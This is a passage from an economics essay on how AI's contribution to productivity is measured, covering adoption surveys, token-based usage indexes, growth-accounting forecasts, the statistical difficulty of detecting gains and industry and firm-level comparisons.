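The amount of AI use could change a lot without affecting the adoption rate. If everyone who now uses AI for an hour a week started using it for ten, the share of firms that report using it would stay the same. The ABS asked about intensity of use for 2018 and 2021, but on different scales, so Highfill and Samuels had to reduce all the answers to yes or no. They counted even testing AI as use.

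### Can firms say what they spend on AI?

Spending would be a better guide to how intensively firms use AI, but existing surveys combine AI with other software, and firms often can't separate the two. If a company pays $130 for an office suite that cost $100 before the supplier added an AI assistant, it could reasonably report its AI spending as $0, $30 or $130.

The Census Bureau planned to ask about AI expenses in the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which covers company finances. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) supports such a question but warns that AI may become harder to tell from software as suppliers build machine learning into existing products. It also objects to the bureau's plan to drop a question on software investment. Without that figure, it would be hard to tell whether a rise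 in reported AI spending was new spending or ordinary software spending relabelled as AI. The 2024 data came out on 24 November 2026, Newsroom America reports, so a similar delay would put the first AI figures in late 2027.

Payment records are available sooner. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, counts how many of its customers pay AI companies. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half did in September 2026. This is about twice the BTOS rate, even though Ramp's count leaves out free tools and AI built into other software. Ramp's customers are evidently not typical of US firms, and Goldschlag argues that Ramp's count can't show national trends without reweighting.

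Ramp's index could also fall while AI use rises. If a firm cancels its chatbot subscription because its office suite now includes an assistant, it stops paying an AI company and drops out of the count.

### Counting tokens

AI providers already measure use, because they bill many customers by the token. Brookings proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index based on these records. Providers would report how much text, images and other output their models produce. The index would convert these amounts into a common unit, "normalized token equivalents", and group the totals by the customer's industry and region. Unlike the surveys, it would distinguish firms that use AI heavily from those that rarely use it.

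But a token isn't a unit of economic value. Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle 10,000 claims a year. In the second year it switches to a cheaper model that writes out much longer reasoning before each decision but decides equally well.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled with AI | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Tokens per claim | 2,000 | 10,000 | +400% |
| Total tokens | 20 million | 100 million | +400% |
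| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | −90% |
| Spending on tokens | $200 | $100 | −50% |

Token use is five times as high and spending has halved, but the insurer gets exactly what it got before. This pattern is plausible because models' answers have been getting longer while the price of a token has fallen.

Normalising the tokens doesn't solve this. Converting them by price turns the index into a measure of spending, and converting them by computing power turns it into a measure of hardware use. Converting them by benchmark score brings back the question of how much a better score is worth to the user. The index would be most useful for comparing similar firms that use the same model for the same task, but those conditions rarely hold across a whole industry.

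Brookings expects the index to help explain productivity figures. If productivity rises along with AI use, the article attributes the gain to technology. If use is heavy but productivity growth is low, the article suggests that the benefits may take forms that GDP doesn't capture. But that pattern is just as consistent with AI that isn't very useful, and token counts don't show which explanation is right.

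### Who appears in a provider's records?

When AI is built into another product, the AI provider's customer is often not the user. If an insurer rents claims software from a company that sends each claim to an AI provider's model, the provider bills the software company. An index of AI use based on the customer's industry would then record the use under software, even though the work is insurance. The more AI reaches firms through other products, the more the index would overstate use in the software industry and understate it elsewhere.

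Token counts from AI providers would miss some use entirely. If a bank downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, no outside provider counts the tokens. The counts would also miss a conventional fraud-detection model, which produces a risk score rather than tokens, even though it may be worth more to the bank than all its chatbots.

AI companies' usage studies are more informative about what people do with AI. Goldschlag describes Anthropic's first Economic Index, from 2025, which matched conversations with its models to the tasks that make up different occupations. Software development and writing accounted for about half of the use. In 36 percent of occupations, people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks. Researchers at Microsoft did similar work with conversations from its Copilot chatbot, where the most common tasks involved gathering, processing and communicating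 information. Each study covers only one company's users, though, and a conversation doesn't always show who is having it. A student's programming exercise can look much like a programmer's work.

Companies choose what to publish and can stop at any time. An AI company raising money has a reason to show that its products are widely used, and it may want to hide which industries are leaving for a competitor. Brookings wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to set common standards, which would make the numbers more comparable, but someone would still have to check them.

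Confidentiality limits what statisticians can publish even when they have the data. Because the Census Bureau has to protect individual firms, about 28 percent of the state-level figures in BTOS are missing. The problem would be worse with data from AI providers. If only two of them served an industry, each could subtract its own sales from the published total and learn the other's.

Brookings proposes that providers remove names and combine the data before sharing them. That protects customers but prevents researchers from checking whether firms that use more AI produce more. Goldschlag prefers agreements for AI companies to give their customer lists to the Census Bureau, which could match them confidentially to its employment records. The bureau already matches patents to firms in a similar way. For embedded AI, it would also need lists from software suppliers, because those suppliers can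 see which customers have switched on the AI features and how often they use them.

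## How large must AI's effect be before national productivity figures show it?

Suppose claims handling makes up 0.5 percent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by a fifth. The country gets the same service and has resources worth 0.1 percent of GDP left over for other uses, so TFP rises by about 0.1 percent. This reasoning comes from Hulten's theorem, named after Charles Hulten:

**TFP gain ≈ share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks**

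The rule is an approximation for small changes in competitive markets. Economists use it to estimate the gain to expect from AI, which they can then compare with the ordinary ups and downs of the national figures.

### One formula, results ten times apart

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the formula in 2024 to forecast a TFP gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used different inputs in *AI and Growth* and got 0.68 points. The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

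| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of GDP that AI affects, 4.6 percent for Acemoglu and 30 percent for Aghion and Bunel. Multiplying the next two gives the average saving, 14 percent for Acemoglu and 23 percent for Aghion and Bunel. So they disagree mostly about how far AI will spread and much less about how much it saves where people use it.

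Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent from a study of the abilities that jobs require. Task-by-task studies of jobs found that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks. For the second row, both forecasts start from research on computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu kept that figure. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent after ten years.

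Most of the AI price indexes described earlier fell faster than 22 percent a year, which supports the higher figure. But an insurer also has to connect the model to its own systems, and Soto and colleagues note that such adjustment costs are often high and hard to observe. These costs do not necessarily fall when tokens get cheaper.

Aghion and Bunel got 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, using the lowest and highest inputs they considered plausible. Later estimates fall in much the same range. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the OECD, extended Acemoglu's method in *Miracle or Myth?* and got 0.3 to 0.9 points. A 2026 model by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and others, which Anthropic published, has three scenarios for the years to 2030. The Stone Center converts the results to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year.

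*AI Economics* (2026), a post on a personal website, reports that Anthropic's Economic Index put the gain at 0.7 to 1.8 points, using data on what people do with Claude. People probably use Claude most often for work it does well, so their savings may not be typical of the rest of the economy.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. If it matches information technology in the United States around 2000, it will add 0.8 points. They expect this boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

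### An estimate from reported time savings

Workers' own reports of time saved provide a check on AI's effect so far. If the 41 percent of US workers who used generative AI in late 2025 saved 3.8 percent of their working time, as users in the South Korean survey did, AI freed 0.41 × 3.8, or about 1.6 percent, of all working time. With labour's share at 57 percent, workers could use that time to produce about 0.9 percent more output, or 0.3 points a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release.

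This estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because it assumes that people turned all the saved time into output, and the Korean survey found little sign of that. However, a poll by a Korean business group put the time saving at 17 percent. The same arithmetic gives 1.3 points a year, which is more than the recent rise in US productivity growth. Either the poll's respondents overestimated their savings or they didn't turn most of the saved time into output.

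### Why faster tasks add less to output

Most experiments measure one step in a longer process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

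| Activity per developer | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

A 180 percent rise in commits led to a 30 percent rise in releases. The number of new apps also grew in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

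People still have to plan, review and test, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if a product needs the two in fixed proportions. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate 0.25. To see what this implies, take a simplified case in which code and human effort have equal weight:

**output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)**

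If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. With unlimited code, output would rise by only 26 percent.

Measuring the gain at the wrong stage can greatly overstate the expected effect on the economy. Suppose software development makes up 2 percent of GDP. If 2.8 times as many commits meant 2.8 times as much software, the cost of software would fall by 64 percent and TFP would rise by 1.3 percent. If software output instead grew in line with releases, to 1.3 times its earlier level, the cost would fall by 23 percent and TFP would rise by less than 0.5 percent. Releases are an imperfect measure too, since each one may contain more than before. The study also does not measure quality directly and leaves out software that companies write for internal use.

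*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. The company approached this target after ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they began using AI, then kept growing with use. After controlling for other changes in each month, the researchers attribute a 1.5-fold increase to AI, but this estimate is somewhat uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use it.

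The extra pull requests were larger than before, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the share later reversed did not rise. But each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Automated tools took over much of the reviewing, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. If that lets mistakes through, the harm may appear only later. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

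Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls the time people spend checking AI's work a "verification tax". He cites a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, largely because of the time spent prompting it, waiting for it and correcting its work. The trial used tools from early 2025, and the newer studies of programmers suggest that the balance between time saved and time lost has since improved. Checking may still take a lot of time in law or medicine, where mistakes are serious and harder to spot than a program that won't run.

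### How many years of data would it take?

US productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. A standard deviation of 1.5 points is roughly right for the annual figures since the mid-2000s. An average over several years is steadier, and its standard error is 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of years. By a common rule of thumb, a change stands out from the noise when it is at least two standard errors, which gives:

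**years needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ rise in growth)²**

For a rise of 0.5 points, that is (3 ÷ 0.5)², or 36 years. For a rise of 1.5 points, it is four years.

Even this is optimistic, because when the true rise is exactly two standard errors, the measured rise will fall below that mark about half the time by chance. The formula also assumes that economists know what growth would have been without AI. If they estimate it from average growth over the 18 years from 2005 to 2022, that average has its own standard error of about 0.35 points.

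| True rise in growth, points a year | Years to reach two standard errors | Years for an 80% chance of passing that mark | Years to reach two standard errors, with the earlier average estimated from 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (Acemoglu) | about 1,800 | about 3,700 | Never |
| 0.5 | 36 | 73 | Never |
| 0.68 (Aghion and Bunel) | 19 | 39 | Never |
| 1.0 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 2.1 (the most extreme Korinek scenario) | 2 | 4 | 2 |

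"Never" means that more years of AI data wouldn't help, because the earlier average is too uncertain. Adding older data to that average doesn't solve the problem, since growth in the 1990s had different causes. If Aghion and Bunel are right that the boost is temporary, a gain of 0.68 points could begin and end within ten years without being detectable in the figures.

The estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel are for TFP. If firms respond to better technology by investing more, labour productivity eventually rises more than TFP does, perhaps by 1.1 points instead of 0.68. The effect would then show up in national figures sooner, but it would still take several years.

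Very large effects would show up quickly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Even a rise in GDP growth from 2 to 4.5 percent, if it came from productivity alone, would reach two standard errors in less than two years. They think it matters whether people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Hulten's rule can mislead for the same reason when costs fall a long way, since a task that has become nearly free makes up little of GDP and leaves little more to save.

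### Cycles, long swings and revisions

The calculation treats each year's growth as independent of the last. If good years tend to follow good years, several years of data contain less information than the calculation assumes. With a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring years, detecting a rise of 0.5 points takes 54 years instead of 36. If good years tend to be followed by bad ones, with a correlation of −0.2, it takes 24. Quarterly data don't help much, because they divide the same growth into smaller and noisier pieces.

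Business cycles also make AI's effect harder to detect. When orders pick up, firms often run their machines for longer and push their staff harder before they hire, so output per hour rises without any new technology. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (TFP) series removes an estimate of this effect, known as utilisation. In the four quarters to mid-2026, TFP grew by 1.1 percent before the adjustment but fell by 0.42 percent after it. This estimated adjustment of 1.5 percentage points is larger than most forecasts of AI's yearly contribution.

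The adjusted figure probably reflects noise in the series over such short periods, rather than American technology getting worse during a year of rapid progress in AI. The series' annualized quarterly growth rate fell from 2.35 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to −2.19 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

The figures also change after publication. In November 2026 BLS raised productivity growth for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The TFP figures above date from August, before this revision. If the revision carries over in full to TFP, it would add almost 0.2 percentage points to TFP growth for the four quarters.

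### The figures in late 2026

The latest yearly rise in output per hour outside farming, 2.1 percent, is close to the average since the end of 2019. That average is 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, gives a longer comparison for the whole business sector:

| Growth, percent a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
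|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TFP, adjusted for utilisation | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Output per hour has therefore grown one percentage point a year faster since 2023. With three and a half years of data, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points, so the true change in trend could plausibly be anything from a small fall to a rise of more than 2.5 points. By contrast, the 1.8-point gap between the first two periods is almost three times its own standard error.

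Li finds that investment and utilisation together contributed 1.3 points of the recent growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. They account for roughly 0.6 points of the one-point rise, and TFP for 0.2. Most of the remainder should reflect a more skilled and experienced workforce.

Headline productivity figures can easily mislead in either direction. Frey contrasts headline growth of 1.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025 with growth of 0.2 percent in the San Francisco Fed's data. But the 1.8 percent is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, while the 0.2 percent covers a whole year. Although Frey describes both as labour productivity, the Fed's data measure total factor productivity adjusted for utilisation, so the 0.2 percent figure probably also leaves out the contribution of new equipment.

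### What each reading requires

The timing of the pickup supports Carollo and colleagues, who trace it mostly to causes older than generative AI. Growth was already faster in 2023, when fewer than 5 percent of US companies in the Census Bureau's survey reported using AI. If they are right, something else raised growth by most of a percentage point, and investment and utilisation could have done so. AI could still have contributed 0.3 points a year, in line with the estimate from time savings, without a visible effect on the national figures. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects later.

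Another common explanation for strong productivity growth is weak hiring. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent while hours grew by 0.1 percent. Economists interviewed in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) linked strong productivity to this combination, and the article doesn't attribute it to AI. But productivity is output per hour, so slow growth in hours is more a part of the figure than an explanation for it. Firms may be hiring little because few new workers are available, or because AI lets them produce more with the staff they have.

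On the more optimistic reading, the figures show the start of a gain from AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) tested this with a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the estimated probability of a high-growth period was 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on TFP.

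The late 1990s looked similar at first. When the bank's economists ran the model with data only up to 1997, both probabilities were rising and labour productivity gave the stronger signal, but neither was conclusive, even though the boom was already under way. They see this as a reason for cautious optimism, and note that economists at the time had even less evidence because their data had not yet been revised. But one boom is not enough to tell how often the same pattern appears and no boom follows.

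The optimistic reading is right only if the new capital starts to earn a normal return. Growth accounting assumes that a data centre does so as soon as it enters the capital stock. If many data centres are new and not yet fully used, measured TFP will be low for a while and then recover. Unmeasured investment in reorganising work, as in the J-curve, would have a similar effect. If the data centres never earn a normal return, TFP will stay low.

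Utilisation should help separate the two readings, because firms can't keep pushing staff and machines harder every year. If utilisation stops rising and output per hour still grows by about 2.5 percent a year, better technology or more capital must be making up the difference. If growth falls back towards 1.5 percent, much of the recent pickup was probably temporary. Even sustained growth of 2.5 percent wouldn't show that AI was the cause, since US productivity growth has sped up and slowed down without AI before.

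## Can differences between industries or firms show what AI contributed?

National productivity figures mix AI's effect with everything else that happened in the same years. Comparing industries or firms can remove some of the other influences, because a recession or a rise in interest rates hits both those that use AI and those that don't.

Economists call the usual method difference-in-differences. Suppose productivity in an industry that uses a lot of AI grew by 1 percent a year before AI arrived and by 3 percent afterwards, while growth in an industry that uses little AI went from 1 to 2 percent. A before-and-after comparison of the first industry would attribute 2 percentage points of growth to AI. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 1 point that the other industry gained, which leaves 1 point. The two industries can start with different growth rates, but the method assumes that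 without AI those rates would have changed by the same amount, which nobody can check directly.

### AI-intensive industries in the US accounts

Highfill and Samuels applied this method to 61 private industries. Their growth figures for 1998–2023 come from a joint BEA-BLS account that splits each industry's output growth into the contributions of its inputs and TFP growth. The Census survey data on AI use covered only 19 broad sectors, so all the industries in a sector got the same rating. They counted a sector as AI-intensive if it was in the top quarter for AI use in 2022. Five sectors qualified: information, real estate and rental, professional services, management of companies, and education. These contain 11 of the 61 industries.

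The equation is:

**growth of an industry in a year = the industry's own average + an effect common to all industries that year + β × (1 if the industry is AI-intensive and the year is after 2021, otherwise 0) + error**

The estimated effect is β. Every industry counts equally, so the published averages are enough to reproduce it:

| Percent a year | AI-intensive, 1998–2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, 1998–2021 | Others, 2022–23 | Estimated effect (β) |
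|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 4.03 | 5.29 | 1.00 | 2.97 | −0.72 |
| Contribution of capital | 1.29 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.46 |
| Contribution of labour | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.94 | −0.76 |
| Contribution of intermediate inputs | 1.26 | 1.63 | 0.13 | 2.14 | −1.65 |
| **TFP growth** | **0.75** | **2.01** | **0.47** | **−0.41** | **2.15** |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.91 | 2.99 | 1.24 | 0.02 | 1.30 |

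TFP growth rose by 1.26 points in the AI-intensive industries and fell by 0.88 points in the others, a difference of about 2.1 points that is significant at the 1 percent level. The labour productivity effect of 1.3 points is significant only at the 10 percent level. This is weak evidence because the study tests 38 outcomes, and about four would reach that level by chance. Highfill and Samuels conclude that AI appears to raise productivity and save inputs, particularly labour and purchased services, but they call their results preliminary.

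### A slump in the comparison group

Almost all of the labour productivity effect comes from the industries that use less AI. Their productivity growth fell from 1.24 percent to almost zero, while growth in the AI-intensive industries barely changed.

The input savings are also relative. AI-intensive industries used more labour and intermediate inputs after 2021 than their earlier growth would suggest, but the increase elsewhere was much larger. The TFP effect comes from this difference in inputs, since output in the AI-intensive industries did not rise significantly relative to the rest. The comparison group includes restaurants, hotels and transport companies, many of which were rehiring and restocking after the pandemic. Attributing the savings to AI assumes that software publishers and law firms would otherwise have increased their inputs as sharply as these businesses did.

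The estimate also depends heavily on whether banks and insurers count as AI-intensive, and their place in the survey rankings has shifted back and forth. When Highfill and Samuels used survey data for 2018 instead of 2022, the TFP effect fell to 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.0. The only change was that finance and insurance replaced education in the top quarter of sectors. The published results imply that TFP growth in the four finance industries fell by roughly 3 points a year after 2021, unless growth in education also changed a lot. Leaving finance out of both groups would give an effect of about 2 points again.

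The data have other weaknesses:

- The period after 2021 covers only two years, or 22 observations of AI-intensive industries.
- The 2022 ratings come from a survey that asked about 2020–2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. They therefore mostly reflect older kinds of AI.
- The AI-intensive group includes software publishers and cloud companies, which make AI as well as use it. Kevin Stiroh kept the makers of information technology apart from its users in his 2002 study, but Highfill and Samuels had no data that would let them do the same.

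### Could one firm in ten have done this?

An extra 2.1 percentage points of growth a year for two years raises an industry's TFP by about 4.3 percent. If only some firms use AI, and the others gain nothing from it, the firms that use it must account for the whole increase. A sector needed a reported adoption rate of about 7 percent to reach the top quarter in 2022, so it is reasonable to assume that one firm in ten uses AI in an AI-intensive industry.

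| Share of the industry's output that AI users produce | Extra TFP growth each user needs per year | Total gain per user after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (users are of average size) | 21 points | 43% |
| 18% (users are nearly twice the average size) | 12 points | 24% |
| 50% (users include most of the largest firms) | 4.3 points | 9% |

The first two rows are hard to believe. Gains of that size occur in some tasks, but few firms raise their overall productivity by a quarter in two years. The last row is possible, though it assumes a lot of AI use. Even among large European firms, only 45 percent had deployed AI, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*.

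Firms that used AI without knowing it would lower the required gain, but the comparison group includes such firms too, and only the difference between the groups counts. The result is also harder to explain because an effect on growth requires new gains every year, and the share of US companies reporting AI use hardly changed between 2021 and 2023. The gains would therefore have to come mostly from firms using AI more intensively or getting better at it. AI may well account for some of the 2.1 points, but probably not most of them.

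### Prices and another year of data

*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), a follow-up by the same economists, applies the same method to prices. Output prices rose by 2.3 percent a year in AI-intensive industries in 2022–23, compared with 5.6 percent in other industries. After allowing for earlier trends, the estimated effect is −2.3 percentage points a year, and it still holds with the 2018 ratings.

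This looks like independent confirmation that AI makes production cheaper, but it mostly isn't. In these accounts, prices and productivity obey an identity:

**growth of output price = contribution of input prices − TFP growth**

That is 4.3 − 2.0 = 2.3 for AI-intensive industries in 2022–23 and 5.2 + 0.4 = 5.6 for the others. The contribution of input prices sped up by about the same amount in both groups, so nearly all of the price effect is the same effect as the TFP one, measured a second time. An error in the price indexes would therefore distort both results.

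The paper's finding on labour's share of costs is more interesting, because it comes mainly from the AI-intensive industries. Their labour share had been falling by about 0.1 percentage points a year, but fell by 0.9 points a year in 2022–23. In the other industries it rose by 0.2 points. Highfill and Samuels make no causal claim. AI that replaces workers would lower labour's share, but so would layoffs at technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic.

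In April 2026 the two agencies extended their industry accounts to 2024. BEA (2026) reports that nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries had faster TFP growth in 2021–24 than the economy as a whole. Yet TFP growth for the whole economy slipped from 0.66 percent a year in 1997–2021 to 0.60 percent in 2021–24. Manufacturing's contribution fell the most, from 0.25 percentage points to −0.05. That drop and smaller ones in construction, transport, government and elsewhere slightly outweighed gains in other sectors, chiefly services, finance and real estate. The information sector, where AI use is among the highest, contributed 0.11 points, slightly less than before.

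BEA also warns about real estate, one of the 11 industries. The industry includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, and the accounts use different kinds of prices for its output and its inputs. Some of its TFP growth may come from this mismatch.

### The same pattern in other data

Studies with other data also find that industries using more AI have grown faster. Çakır Melek and Miller of the Kansas City Fed compared industries' AI adoption rates with their growth in output per hour from late 2023 to mid-2025. Each additional percentage point of adoption was associated with growth about 0.2 percentage points faster. Differences in adoption explained 19 percent of the variation in growth between industries, but only 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry contributed to the national pickup in growth.

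If AI alone explained the 0.2 points, each additional firm that adopted it would have to grow about 20 points a year faster, assuming it was of average size. That is the same implausible figure as in the first row of the table above, so something else that goes along with AI use probably contributes to the difference.

Differences in education may explain some of the growth that appears to come from AI. Bass and Leukhina (2025), in *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery*, found that industries with more college graduates also tended to grow faster. AI use is often common in these same industries, and with only a few dozen industries to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of education from that of AI.

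Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a relationship of similar size in Europe and the United States. The similarity makes a purely American explanation, such as US fiscal policy, less likely. It doesn't rule out a cause common to both, such as a lasting advantage for office work that people can do from home.

Comparing the same industry in different places is one way to deal with such causes. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels compared US states, using workers' own reports of frequent AI use in 2025–26. An industry's output had grown faster after 2020 in states where its workers reported more use. A cause that affects an industry equally across the country can't explain this difference. But growth that began two years before ChatGPT can't have come from generative AI, and companies that were already expanding may have found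 it easier to buy AI later. The study also used the Census Bureau's adoption rates, though only by industry, and did not find the same pattern with them.

### When every industry uses AI

Even a perfect comparison of heavy and light AI users would measure only the difference between them. In the made-up cases below, each group produces half of the economy's output.

| What AI does to annual productivity growth | Heavy users | Light users | Estimated effect | Effect on the whole economy |
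|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only heavy users | +2 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Helps both, but heavy users more | +3 | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| Shifts business from light to heavy users | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Helps both equally | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The first three cases give the same estimate, although the total ranges from zero to 2 points. In the fourth, the method finds no effect even though AI transforms the economy. The method relies on differences between industries or firms, and these shrink as AI's gains spread more evenly.

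There may no longer be any firms unaffected by AI to use as a comparison group. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) proposes a study of Canadian firms that measures each firm's exposure to AI by the share of its 2019–2021 payroll that went to occupations whose tasks a language model can perform, rather than by its reported AI use. Since every firm has some such work, the design can compare more exposed firms with less exposed ones, but it can't show what would have happened with no exposure. Agyekum has so far tested the design only on simulated data for 20,000 firms, so it provides no estimate of AI's effect.

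Researchers often check whether their groups were moving in parallel before the new technology arrived. In the simulations, a common version of this check gave false alarms far too often when there were about 40 industries. This is a risk for industry studies such as Highfill and Samuels's, which has only 19 sectors.

Gains also reach light users through other firms. A builder who never uses a chatbot may buy better design software because the supplier's programmers use AI. If the price index doesn't reflect the improvement, the gain can appear in the builder's TFP, which raises growth in the comparison group and shrinks the estimated effect. AI skills also spread between firms. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) estimates that doubling the AI expertise a firm can draw on from other firms raises its sales by about 0.3 percent, compared with about 1 percent for doubling its own AI staff. These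 effects are small, but a firm in the comparison group may draw on many others at once.

Competition can instead make the estimate too high. If an insurer uses AI to win customers from a rival, its sales per employee rise and the rival's fall. Comparing the two firms then treats the rival's loss as part of AI's benefit.

### What comparisons of firms add

Firm-level data allow researchers to compare companies in the same industry, but well-run companies are more likely both to adopt AI and to do well without it. Weak companies may also turn to AI to catch up. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* gives this as one reason its 2026 comparison of large US companies found no clear link between AI use and revenue per employee.

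*AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (2026), addresses this problem using data on more than 12,000 European and US firms. The researchers matched each European firm with similar US firms and used the US firms' adoption rate to predict whether the European firm would use AI. How well the European firm is managed can't affect that prediction. With this method, they estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent, mostly in medium and large firms, without reducing employment in the short run.

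The prediction could still be wrong if the kinds of firms that adopt AI in the United States have done better in Europe for other reasons. Large firms that invest heavily in software, for example, might gain from cloud computing as well as from AI. The matching makes the groups comparable on size and sector, but it can't remove an advantage that similar firms share on both continents.

If AI users produce half of an industry's output, a 4 percent gain for each of them raises the industry's labour productivity by 2 percent. That is fairly close to the BEA estimate of 1.3 points a year, or 2.6 percent over two years. If users produce only a tenth of output, the gain is 0.4 percent. Even where the figures are close, the European result is only weak support for the American one, because productivity rose in the European firms through more capital per worker, while in the US industries capital's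 contribution fell and TFP rose.

Experiments avoid the problem that those who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven experiments on a large cross-border shopping platform in 2023–24. The platform built AI into parts of its service and randomly assigned customers or products to the new or the old version. Many shoppers would have had no reason to mention AI in a survey.

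The results depended on what the AI replaced. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3 percent, but customers in the control group had no live help. Sales rose by about 2 to 3 percent when AI wrote product descriptions or refined search queries, a task that older machine learning already handled. AI had no detectable effect in advertising. The four uses that raised sales brought in about $5 a year per customer. Managers had picked the tasks they thought most promising, so the average effect across all the platform's work is probably lower.

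This is strong evidence that embedded AI raised the platform's sales, but weaker evidence of a gain for the economy, because some customers may have bought from the platform instead of another shop. Fang and colleagues note that competition could offset the gains once the whole industry adopts AI. Shoppers still benefit if they find a better product, but sales figures don't measure this.

*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviews 44 firm-level studies and finds that AI has positive but limited effects on average. Only six of the studies compare firms that develop AI with firms that buy it. In one of the six, which uses French data, developers were still more productive than non-adopters after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the firms, but buyers were not. Firms get embedded AI mainly by buying it, so this result casts doubt on simple comparisons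 that find large gains among its users.

This doesn't show that buying AI is useless. Castellacci points out that a yes-or-no measure of AI use averages over all of a firm's applications, some of which may be valuable and others not. He suggests studying individual applications, but only four of the 44 studies recorded what the AI was for.

Software suppliers could provide a better test of embedded AI, because they decide when each customer gets a new feature. If an accounting software company switched on its AI assistant for randomly chosen customers six months early, researchers could compare those customers' output and working hours with the others'. The supplier would have to switch it on for whole local markets at a time to include the effects of competition, so that a gain one accountant made by taking clients from another in the same town would cancel out. The test would still miss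 effects that take longer than six months, such as those from reorganising a business, unless the supplier was willing to keep some customers waiting for years.

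## What does mismeasurement change for policy?

Governments and central banks must make decisions about AI before economists agree on how much it contributes to the economy. An error in the statistics matters to them only if the correct figure would have led to a different decision, and the same error can matter for decisions about interest rates but hardly at all for those about taxes.

### Interest rates

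The Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation in the PCE price index. If that index counts price increases for added AI features as inflation, the Fed may keep interest rates too high, reducing employment and investment. If officials count on a productivity gain from AI that never arrives, they may set rates too low and let inflation rise.

A rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 gives a rough idea of the sizes:

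**interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap**

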